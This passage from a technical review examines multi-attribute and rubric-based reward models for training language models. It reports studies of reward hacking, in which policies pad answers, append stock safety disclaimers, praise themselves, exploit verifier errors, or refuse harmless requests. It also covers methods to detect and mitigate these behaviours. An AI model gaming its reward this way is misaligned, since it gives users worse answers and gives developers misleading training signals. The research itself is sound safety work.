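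*ODIN* (2024) trained its reward models on 22,065 comparisons from the Open Assistant data. It then used them to train the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna on about 7,500 prompts, with either PPO or ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 judged each policy against the starting model on 300 prompts. Because GPT-4 also favours longer responses, *ODIN* tried many training settings and compared the best score each method reached at each average response length.

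At every length above 210 tokens (the starting model averaged 220), ODIN's policies scored higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward, even though the ordinary-reward runs could also use a length penalty and a cap on the reward, and had a larger computing budget. Eight students then compared responses from policies that wrote about equally long answers, with 60 prompts at each of three lengths. They preferred ODIN's policies at all three, and by more as length increased. Length therefore cannot account for these results, as it could in most comparisons of this kind.

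It is less clear whether the quality score is independent of length. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by only 0.9 points. But the paper also reports accuracy separately for pairs in which the annotators preferred the longer response and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one.

| Reward model | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred |
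|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, quality score only | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Annotators preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The table therefore implies that the ordinary reward model favoured it in about 78% of pairs, and ODIN's quality score still favoured it in about 73%. A score can favour longer responses this often and have no overall correlation with length because ODIN, like ArmoRM's verbosity correction, measures the correlation across many prompts, not between answers to the same prompt.

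### Attribute heads as support for a single score

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ODIN did worse when policies were trained on prompts unlike those its reward model had learned from. As a remedy, the paper proposes SMORM, which puts a single-score head and several attribute heads on one language model and trains everything together. The single-score head learns from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the attribute heads learn from ratings with squared error. The reward can come from the single-score head alone (SMORM-F), the average of the attribute heads (SMORM-L), or both (SMORM-M).

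#### Tests outside the training distribution

The reward models were trained on 80,000 comparisons collected by Skywork and on HelpSteer2's ratings of responses that also appear in those comparisons. The policy, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma, was then trained using PPO without a KL penalty on 20,000 samples from a different collection, Unified-Feedback. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback served as the gold model. Best-of-N sampling used values of N up to 405, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 5.

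| Reward | Gold score under PPO | Gold score under best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Fell | Rose modestly |
| GRM, a single score trained to keep its ability to generate text | Rose | Fell |
| Separate single-score and attribute models, averaged | Rose steadily | Rose, but stayed below the single-score baseline |
| SMORM-F and SMORM-M | Rose most | Rose most |

ODIN's decline suggests that length was not the only flaw the policy could exploit. Averaging two separately trained models helped under PPO, but in best-of-N the weaker attribute model limited the combination's performance. With reward models built on the stronger Mistral 7B, neither the single-score baseline nor GRM showed clear reward hacking on the new prompts, so a better base model reduced reward hacking even without attributes.

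SMORM's curves are still rising at a KL divergence of 5, but they may turn down later, so they do not show that SMORM is immune to reward hacking. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that aggressive optimisation against an imperfect proxy always harms quality once the KL divergence is large enough.

GPT-4o also compared the trained policies on 500 prompts. The SMORM-F policy won 75.7% of comparisons against a policy trained on an ordinary reward model and 69.5% against the GRM policy. Some of this margin could be due to length, because GPT-4o's instructions listed "level of detail" among the qualities to rate and the comparison, unlike ODIN's, did not match responses for length.

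#### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why SMORM-F, which ignores the attribute heads when it scores a response, does about as well as SMORM-M. Let s be the single score of a response and m the average of its attribute scores. Under certain conditions, there are constants c and ε such that every response satisfies

m ≥ c·s − ε.

The proof replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with squared error, so that the single head and the attribute heads both have closed-form solutions. It then splits the attribute heads into a part that points the same way as the single head, which gives c·s, and a remainder. The remainder is at most ε because the theorem assumes that the language model's internal states have bounded size.

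The definitions imply that c is the average lead of chosen over rejected responses in m, the attribute average, divided by their average lead in s, the single score. If these leads are 0.4 and 0.8, c is 0.5. The main condition is that the lead in m isn't negative, which is reasonable because annotators tend to choose responses that rate well.

The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on ε, for which the paper gives no value. Suppose c is 0.5, ε is 3 and both scores run from 0 to 4. The theorem then guarantees only that a response with the highest possible single score has an attribute average of at least −1, which is true of every response. The paper correctly argues that a higher single score "implies a strictly higher lower bound" on the attribute average, but a response with a higher lower bound can still have a lower attribute average. The remainder could also cause problems under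 optimisation, because a policy that raises s by moving in directions the attribute heads do not share makes the remainder larger.

The theorem does not depend on joint training either. The proof treats the internal states as given, so it would also apply if the single head and the attribute heads were fitted afterwards to a frozen model. The value of c depends on a product of internal states and ratings, which is the same whether or not anyone trains attribute heads. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' argument that the link disappears (c = 0) if nobody trains them. Finally, m is the attribute heads' estimate of the response's quality, not the quality itself.

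Their second theorem does concern joint training. Each extra task adds information about the shared parameters, so the predictions vary less from one training sample to another. This argument assumes that the estimates have no systematic error, but over-optimisation usually exploits systematic errors.

#### The HelpSteer2 case study

The experiments give more detail on how joint training affects the attribute scores. Zhang and colleagues trained attribute heads on HelpSteer2 alone, then trained them together with a single head on 40,000 comparisons, and ran both models on RM-Bench. The table shows how much higher the better response scored on each attribute, on average, with the variance in brackets.

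| Attribute head | Same style, ratings only | Same style, joint training | Better answer longer, joint training | Better answer shorter, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 (0.83) | 0.43 (0.62) | 0.57 (0.67) | 0.28 (0.70) |
| Correctness | 0.00 (1.55) | 0.43 (0.68) | 0.43 (0.61) | 0.44 (0.93) |
| Coherence | 0.07 (0.74) | 0.29 (0.41) | 0.34 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.55) |
| Complexity | 0.17 (1.29) | −0.02 (0.11) | 0.26 (0.16) | −0.30 (0.16) |
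| Verbosity | 0.00 (0.55) | 0.01 (0.08) | −0.30 (0.20) | 0.33 (0.20) |

When trained on ratings alone, the correctness head gave right and wrong answers in the same style the same average score. After joint training, it would score the right answer higher about 70% of the time, if the score differences are normally distributed. The complexity and verbosity heads also became much less noisy on pairs that do not differ in style, so they cause fewer ranking errors.

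The last row shows that the heads' names can be misleading, however. A verbosity head should give longer answers higher scores, but the jointly trained head gives the better answer a lower score when it is longer and a higher score when it is shorter. Unless the researchers reversed the sign of verbosity when they normalised the scores, joint training turned the verbosity head into a measure of brevity. The version trained on ratings alone hardly responded to length, scoring the better answer 0.05 higher in both cases. ArmoRM's attribute scores are frozen, so they can't change in this way.

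Zhang and colleagues also used SMORM's attribute heads to track policies during out-of-distribution training. Under an ordinary reward model, only the complexity and verbosity scores rose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Under SMORM-F, all five rose. The result for the ordinary reward model is fairly good evidence that an attribute breakdown can reveal reward hacking as it develops, because the heads played no part in that reward. The SMORM-F result is weaker evidence, because the heads share a language model with the reward that trained the policy. It is also not clear that a rise in all five scores is good, since one of them is verbosity.

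### Choosing weights to steer the policy

SteerLM, the NVIDIA method from the HelpSteer work, lets users specify attribute scores in their instructions. The model learns to imitate responses that had those scores, so control is weakest for combinations that are rare in the training data. In HelpSteer2, for example, helpfulness and correctness ratings are closely correlated, so few answers are entirely correct but not at all helpful.

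Directional Preference Alignment, which a team overlapping with ArmoRM's published in 2024, gives the policy a set of weights instead of a set of scores. The weights represent a user's preference as a direction in the space of attribute scores, and their squares sum to 1. Training samples several responses for a prompt and a direction, keeps the one with the highest weighted sum of scores, and fine-tunes the policy on that response. Because the directions vary during training, a user can later change the trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity without retraining the model. The team demonstrated this on Mistral 7B.

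The formula Σw/β predicts the shape of the trade-off any such method can offer, at least under light optimisation. In the table, both attributes have variance 1 and β is 1.

| Weights | Shift in the two attributes, correlation 0.6 | Shift in the two attributes, correlation 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 and 0.60 | 1.00 and 0.94 |
| (0, 1) | 0.60 and 1.00 | 0.94 and 1.00 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.44 and −0.12 | 0.24 and 0.15 |

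When two attributes have a correlation of 0.6, weights of 0.8 and −0.6 raise the first and lower the second, but give up more than half of the gain. At 0.94, moving all the weight from one attribute to the other hardly changes the result, and even a large negative weight does not lower the second. Steering works between attributes that vary independently, such as helpfulness and verbosity in HelpSteer2's ratings, but can do little between attributes that raters hardly told apart.

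A trade-off curve measured with the same scores that trained the policy shows that the policy responds to the weights, but not that responses with higher correctness scores are more often correct. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses a stricter design. It trains a policy on a reward built from visible features (length, repetition, relevance to the question and question type) and checks whether a separate gold model's score rises steadily with that reward.

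### Recovering the reward from a trained policy

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from the trained policy and work backwards to the reward. They need only samples from the policy before and after training. Under the known optimum of the RLHF objective, the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely training made it, plus a constant for the prompt. A network can learn this quantity by solving a recognition task. It receives one response from the trained policy and four from the starting model, and must pick out the trained policy's. The probability that a given candidate is the right one is

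e^(R_i) / (e^(R_1) + … + e^(R_5)),

where R_i is the network's score for candidate i, and β is absorbed into its scale. The starting model's probabilities and the constant cancel, so the network can train with an ordinary classification loss.

A sparse autoencoder then splits the network's last internal state into features, each with a fixed weight, so the reconstructed reward is a weighted sum of the features, as in SARM. To find the features behind a known kind of hacking, the researchers compute each feature's average contribution across 100 to 500 hacked responses. They flag a feature if this average is positive and more than two standard deviations above the feature's usual contribution.

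The method was tested (with Llama 2 7B as the starting model) on policies trained against five known reward models, two of them attribute-based.

The rank correlation between the reconstructed and the true reward was 0.81 for ArmoRM, whose weights change with the prompt, and 0.86 to 0.89 for the other four. The paper's introduction gives a figure of at least 0.89 for all five, which contradicts its results. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, new policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won between 45.8% and 49.2% of the time against the original policies, where 50% would mean that GPT-4 could not tell them apart.

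#### Detection

Beigi and colleagues tested detection on three kinds of reward hacking: over-optimisation of a proxy against a gold model, padding of answers, and refusal of harmless requests. They scored each response by the total contribution of the flagged features. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a hacked response scores higher than a normal one. Guessing would give 0.5.

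| Kind of hacking | Flagged features | Proxy reward alone | Simple rule for that kind of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimised proxy | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Padding | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Needless refusals | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

For padding, 22 features stood out, and GPT-4o's descriptions of them fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. A single length score would have merged these. The comparison favours the flagged features because the researchers chose them using labelled examples of the same kind of hacking. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to hacking that someone has already recognised, and that it works only after training has finished. Developers can therefore use it to audit a trained policy but not to catch hacking during the run.

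#### Retraining with different weights

The mitigation experiments are the most direct evidence here that changing reward weights changes a policy. The researchers continued training the hacked policy in four ways. Method A sets the weights of the flagged features to zero, and Method B makes them negative. Method C keeps the flagged features' total contribution below a limit, using a multiplier like the one in the constrained method of Moskovitz and colleagues. Method D samples several responses, picks the one that scores best under Method B's reward, and fine-tunes on it without reinforcement learning.

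| Method | Gold reward | Proxy minus gold | Win rate at matched length | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| PPO with a length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% |
| A: zero weight | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
| B: negative weight | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| C: limit | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% |
| D: fine-tuning on selected responses | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8% | 11.5% |

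The first two columns come from the over-optimisation experiment, the third from the padding experiment and the fourth from the refusal experiment. Method B beat Method A on every measure. This fits the algebra of a weighted sum, in which giving a feature zero weight does not stop it from rising. Under Method B the policy refused 91.2% of harmful requests, compared with 89.8% before, so it did not reduce needless refusals by answering every request.

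The ranking of the four methods depends on the kind of hacking. Beigi and colleagues call their ranking consistent, with B and C best and D last, but D has the highest win rate at matched length. The four methods also had labelled examples of the fault that the evaluation measured, while the length penalty addresses only one fault and the other baselines had no such examples. The results suggest that a developer who can identify the hacking can largely remove it by reweighting features. Finding hacking that nobody has labelled remains an unsolved problem.

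### Several rewards in one update

Even with good attribute scores and well-chosen weights, the optimiser can lose the distinctions between attributes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used since 2024, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response. With several rewards, the simplest approach is to add them before normalising.

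GDPO, which NVIDIA researchers proposed in 2026, normalises each reward separately within the group and adds the results. The following example has four responses to one mathematical question, with one reward for a correct answer and one for the requested format.

| Response | Correct | Format | Sum | Advantage, sum first | Advantage, normalise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
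| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Only response A is correct. If the optimiser sums the rewards first, A gets the same advantage as two wrong answers in the right format, so the update doesn't depend on which attribute earned the reward. If it normalises each reward first, A gets the largest advantage, because correct answers are rarer in the group than well-formatted ones and the correctness reward has a smaller standard deviation (0.43 against 0.5). In a group of 16 with one correct answer and eight well-formatted ones, the standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.5, so a correct answer counts about twice as much as the right format. The NVIDIA team reports that GDPO outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding, both in correctness and in meeting format and length constraints.

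Normalising each attribute separately can amplify noise when responses hardly differ on an attribute. Suppose four responses have coherence scores of 3.64, 3.65, 3.64 and 3.63. These differences are probably noise, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.007 turns the scores into 0, 1.41, 0 and −1.41, as large a spread as a real difference in correctness would produce. Such groups could easily arise with HelpSteer2's coherence ratings, which bunch near the top of the scale.

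Normalizing each attribute's scores within a group also changes the attribute's effective weight, which becomes its stated weight divided by the standard deviation of its scores in that group. The standard deviation varies from prompt to prompt and shifts as the policy changes. Contributions calculated from the stated weights therefore don't describe what drove the update, even if every attribute score is accurate. A developer who wants an accurate record of training would have to log the standard deviations along with the scores.

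## Training language models against rubrics

A rubric is a set of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a single prompt, and it divides the reward more finely than a fixed list of attributes does. HelpSteer's annotators rated every answer for correctness, whereas a rubric for a question about blood tests in pregnancy might include a criterion that the answer mentions one particular change in the blood. A language model called the verifier checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

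### From safety rules to rubrics

OpenAI developed an early version in which all prompts of one kind share the same criteria. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu et al., 2024) starts from propositions, which are simple statements about a response that a language model can mark as true or false. One example is "referring to safety policies" (The Decoder). Rules then rank responses by which propositions are true of them. In one simplified rule for requests the model should flatly refuse, a response that briefly apologises and says the model can't comply scores 7. Each undesirable quality, such as judgemental language, lowers the score by one point, and a response containing disallowed content scores 1.

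The team uses the rankings to fit a weight for each proposition instead of training on these scores directly. The weighted propositions form a safety score that supplements a reward model trained only for helpfulness. Go and colleagues also weighted a language model's answers to separate questions, but they learned the weights from people's preferences. OpenAI's weights come from rules that the developers wrote, so a change in safety policy requires new rules instead of new human feedback.

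Mu and colleagues report an F1 score of 97.1 for a model trained with rule-based rewards, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The score is high only if a model avoids both unsafe answers and needless refusals. OpenAI had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate rubric for each prompt. A language model writes the rubric from the question and a reference answer, giving each criterion a weight and one of four categories: Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A response that misses an Essential criterion is invalid, while Optional criteria cover style and extra depth. The instructions call for an Optional criterion on conciseness when brevity matters, so padding counts as a minor fault at most.

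Criteria can describe faults as well as merits, and a fault has a negative weight. The usual reward is

R = (weights of the merits present + sizes of the weights of the faults absent) / (sizes of all the weights).

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for naming two warning signs, 2 for advising a visit to a doctor and −2 for inventing a study. The penalty is scored as 2 points for not inventing a study. An answer with the correct dose and the advice, and no invented study, earns (5 + 2 + 2)/12 = 0.75. Inventing a study lowers this to 0.58. A blank answer earns 2/12 = 0.17 because it contains no invented study.

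The difference between two rewards is again exactly the sum of one contribution per criterion. These contributions are easier to interpret than ArmoRM's because the rubric states the weights and each score is a yes or no. However, the verifier assigns these scores, and it can be wrong about every criterion it marks as met.

### A weak verifier and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much those errors matter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub and were generated by language models. In each domain, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

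The reference evaluator was a panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel graded the same responses against the same rubrics and weights, so any gap between its score and the training reward comes from different verdicts on individual criteria.

Every 25 training steps, the team checked 300 test prompts for newly credited criteria, which the verifier judged met at that check but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. If the verifier newly credits five criteria of equal weight and all three panel models reject two of them, the rate is 40%. The team treats the rates as lower bounds because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel model accepts it.

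| | GPT-4o-mini as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

The rates showed no upward trend with the strong verifier but climbed with the weak one. Repeating the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave a similar rise of about 25 points.

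The rate can rise even if the policy isn't finding more errors to exploit, because it also rises when genuine improvement slows. If 12 new credits are genuine and 8 are mistaken, the rate is 40%. If the policy then has less left to improve and gains only 4 genuine credits alongside the same 8 mistaken ones, the rate is 67%. Other measurements show that slower improvement is not the full explanation. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the verifier's own score kept rising.

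On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the policy's score also rose and then fell with the weak verifier, from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper reports a loss of 25% of the gain, but its scores give 19%.) With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Training against the weak verifier therefore produced a better medical model than no training, but the later steps did harm that the training reward did not reflect.

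The rates for the strong verifier are harder to interpret because it agrees with human experts about as well as the panel models do. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that counts met and unmet criteria equally. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected may therefore reflect errors by the panel, or cases on which experts would also disagree.

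### How verifiers go wrong

The researchers collected 53,447 cases from the four runs in which the verifier wrongly gave credit. GPT-5.4 described in one sentence why the verifier had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. One criterion in their data can illustrate all three types. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

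- In a partial compound error (36.0% of cases), the verifier accepts part of a requirement with several parts. The answer says that plasma rises more than red cells but leaves out the dilution.
- In an implicit-as-explicit error (34.6%), the verifier credits something that the answer never states. The answer says that blood counts often look low in pregnancy, and the verifier infers the reason.
- In an imprecise verification error (29.4%), the verifier accepts a related claim or a mention of the topic. The answer says only that the body makes more blood during pregnancy.

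Partial credit was common, although the verifiers were instructed to return "true" only if a response met every part of a criterion. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both verifiers, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret this similarity as a sign that rubric verification has general limits. The sorting procedure may also have made the verifiers look more alike, since GPT-5.4 was instructed to describe only the logical structure of each failure and omit the subject matter.

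Developers can use these error types to repair a rubric. For example, they can split a criterion with two requirements into two criteria, or revise a criterion to require an explicit statement. A conventional reward model would not have revealed these types, because it gives only a single reward and its errors have no labels to collect and sort.

### A stopping signal without judges

Calling three frontier models for every criterion is expensive, so the team looked for a signal in the policy itself. They added the rubric to the policy's instructions, sampled ten responses per prompt, and computed the log-probability of those responses with and without the rubric. The average difference per token is the self-internalization gap. It shrinks as the responses the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it.

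In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time. A developer who stopped training when the gap stopped shrinking would have kept nearly all of the gain the panel could measure.

In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when given the medical rubric as instructions, while the policy trained with the weak verifier never scored above 0.38 without seeing the rubric. Much of what a rubric measures is therefore whether a response happens to cover the listed points, most of which the model could already write when asked. The gap has the same limitation, because it shows how close the policy has come to following the rubric, not whether following the rubric makes a good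 answer.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

To test whether it does, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong verifier against the model it started from, using a panel of models as judges on 500 prompts. When the panel models graded against the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they rated the answers without the rubric, giving marks from 1 to 7 on five qualities and an overall mark, they preferred the original model on 78.4%.

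| Quality, rated without the rubric | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Average length nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The stronger verifier led to smaller declines in the overall mark, which fell by 0.95 in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak verifier. Even so, the science policy trained with the strong verifier won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model.

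However, the instructions for the judges without a rubric said that a response listing many items with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate one. Their correctness scale also counts errors regardless of length, so five false claims earn the lowest mark whether the answer makes ten claims or fifty. This matters because the policy may not have become less accurate per claim. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the content criteria made more claims and more false claims, but the share of false claims was unrelated to the number of criteria met. A patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false statements, and no choice of scale can explain why the conciseness mark fell by half.

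The researchers suspect the cause is what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria by whether each one rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, or the absence of a fault, such as a false statement. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. During training, satisfaction of the presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while that of the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the presence criteria added 13.4 points of reward and the absence criteria subtracted 0.2. If the policy had failed every absence criterion, its reward would still have risen by about 9 points.

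The breakdown by category shows some of the problem. Overall satisfaction rose from 29.2% to 42.7%, but the largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which went from 25.6% to 60.4%. Criteria that require the judge to check whether an answer is true gained only 2.9 points. A developer could reasonably infer that the policy had learned to append stock warnings.

The same breakdown did not show that the answers were becoming bloated. Satisfaction of the style and communication criteria rose by 5.7 points while conciseness fell sharply. The team detected that fall only when judges who had not seen the rubric assessed the answers on a fixed list of general qualities much like HelpSteer's. Fine criteria and broad attributes are therefore better used together, at least until rubrics cover faults more fully. The result also fits Wang and Huang's argument that a policy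 puts too little effort into qualities outside its evaluation.

The evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is correlational. The decline was milder on HealthBench prompts, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, and Mahmoud and colleagues call this consistent with their explanation. But they tested the same policy on both sets of prompts, and it had trained on RubricHub's rubrics, so the balance of HealthBench's rubrics cannot have softened the effect of training. Retraining with more weight on faults would test the explanation directly, and the team names this as a next step. Each configuration also had only one training run, and every judge in the main comparisons was a language model.

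### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training nobody knows which of a verifier's errors the policy has found, or when it found them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted errors of their own. Their environment, CHERRL, computes

training reward = clean score + 0.5 · b,

where one judge supplies the clean score from the rubric and another sets b to 1 if the response contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, praise of the response itself, and a specific output format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests instruction following.

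Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, where the training reward climbed while the clean score stalled or fell. The policy never learned to use blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the special format on HealthBench. The team suspects that both were too rare in ordinary answers for the policy to find them.

The onset ranged from step 68 to step 478 and came earlier for features that were more strongly associated with good answers at the start of training. An odds ratio measures this association by dividing the odds that a successful answer contains the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. On VerInstruct, the favoured words had a ratio of 1.09 and an onset at step 116, the special format had 0.86 and step 301, and self-praise had 0.53 and step 478.

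The covariance formula for weighted sums explains both observations, at least under light optimisation. Here, a feature's covariance with the reward is its covariance with the clean score plus half its variance. The odds ratio reflects the sign of the covariance with the clean score. A yes-or-no feature that appears with frequency p has variance p(1 − p), so the bonus adds about 0.005 to the covariance for a feature in 1% of answers and 0.08 for a feature in 20%. A rare feature that tends to come with bad answers may therefore hardly spread in a run of ordinary length.

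Reward hacking could leave a policy worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the clean reward, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Similar damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark. The policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 there, against 8.5 for the policy trained with the clean reward. The researchers suspect that the language model judging Arena-Hard also gives higher scores to responses with self-praise.

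CHERRL can track the hacking exactly, because the bias has its own term in the reward. A real verifier's bias would instead change some of the individual verdicts from no to yes, and the gain would appear to come from a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly". The planted bonus is also large, since CHERRL counts a clean score above 0.5 as success.

### Credit for content that is missing

A verifier can mark a rubric criterion as met when the response doesn't meet it. In one example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this Vacuous Credit.

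They tested for this by editing responses. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that a chosen criterion required from 1,000 responses that had received credit during training, leaving generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. As a control, they deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, and the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The judges respond to the required content, but only a little. GPT-5.5 may have missed some of the required information, so a few of the awards that survived its deletions may be deserved.

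Under GRPO, such an error can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose four responses deserve rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and the second omits a required action worth 0.2. Training should make the second response less likely, since its reward is 0.075 below the average. If the judge credits the missing action, that response's reward rises to 0.7, which is 0.075 above the new average. The other three then fall below the average, so the update discourages them even though they performed the action.

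MetaRubric sets the credit for each criterion to the lowest of three scores: whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether evidence supports it. A response that scores 1 for satisfaction but 0 for content therefore gets no credit for that criterion. The method also pairs each prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact has changed, and adds a reward for responses from which a small model can answer questions about the case. Between stages of training, it rewrites vague descriptions and raises the weights of the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails.

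On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points for three starting models. The questions have known answers, so this is better evidence than another judge's opinion. But other versions of GRPO, which change the optimiser and not the reward, came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric. Removing the evidence checks from the full method lowered its score by 1.2 points on the hard part of HealthBench and by 2.6 on a dental imaging benchmark.

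The revised rubrics were not better rewards on their own. When Fan and Yoon retrained the original 4-billion-parameter model on the final rubric, it scored 9.0 on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO and 13.0 for MetaRubric. They conclude that the sequence of revisions matters because each one responds to the errors the policy is making at the time. That is plausible, but each figure comes from a single run.

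### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random share of a rubric's criteria at each training step before computing the reward. They don't change the underlying rubric or the verifier. All responses in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

Their argument starts from how much a response's score exceeds its group's average before GRPO normalises it. If each criterion drops out with probability f, the average lead shrinks by the factor 1 − f for every response, and normalising removes that factor. The variance of the lead is

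f(1 − f) · (sum over criteria of w² · d²),

where w is a criterion's weight and d is how far the response's verdict lies above the group average. Compare a response that leads by 4 points on one criterion with another that leads by 1 point on each of four. At f = 0.5, the first lead has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 1. Dropout thus makes the reward noisier for a trick that satisfies one heavy criterion than for a broadly better answer. It does not make the trick less profitable on average, and Yang, Guo and colleagues present the calculation as a motivation, not as an established mechanism.

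They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge on benchmarks outside the training data. Without dropout, over-optimisation occurred much as it did with attribute heads. For the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the verifier's score on the same benchmark rose to 72%. The table gives the average gold score over steps 400 to 600.

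| Policy and domain | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains from dropout are substantial in science but small and uncertain in medicine. In the one setting that the team ran twice, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy scored 26.2 and 23.1 with half the criteria dropped, and the lower score is no better than without dropout. Dropout also slowed the decline from peak scores but did not stop it. The largest science policy lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped and 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because too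 few remained to describe a good answer.

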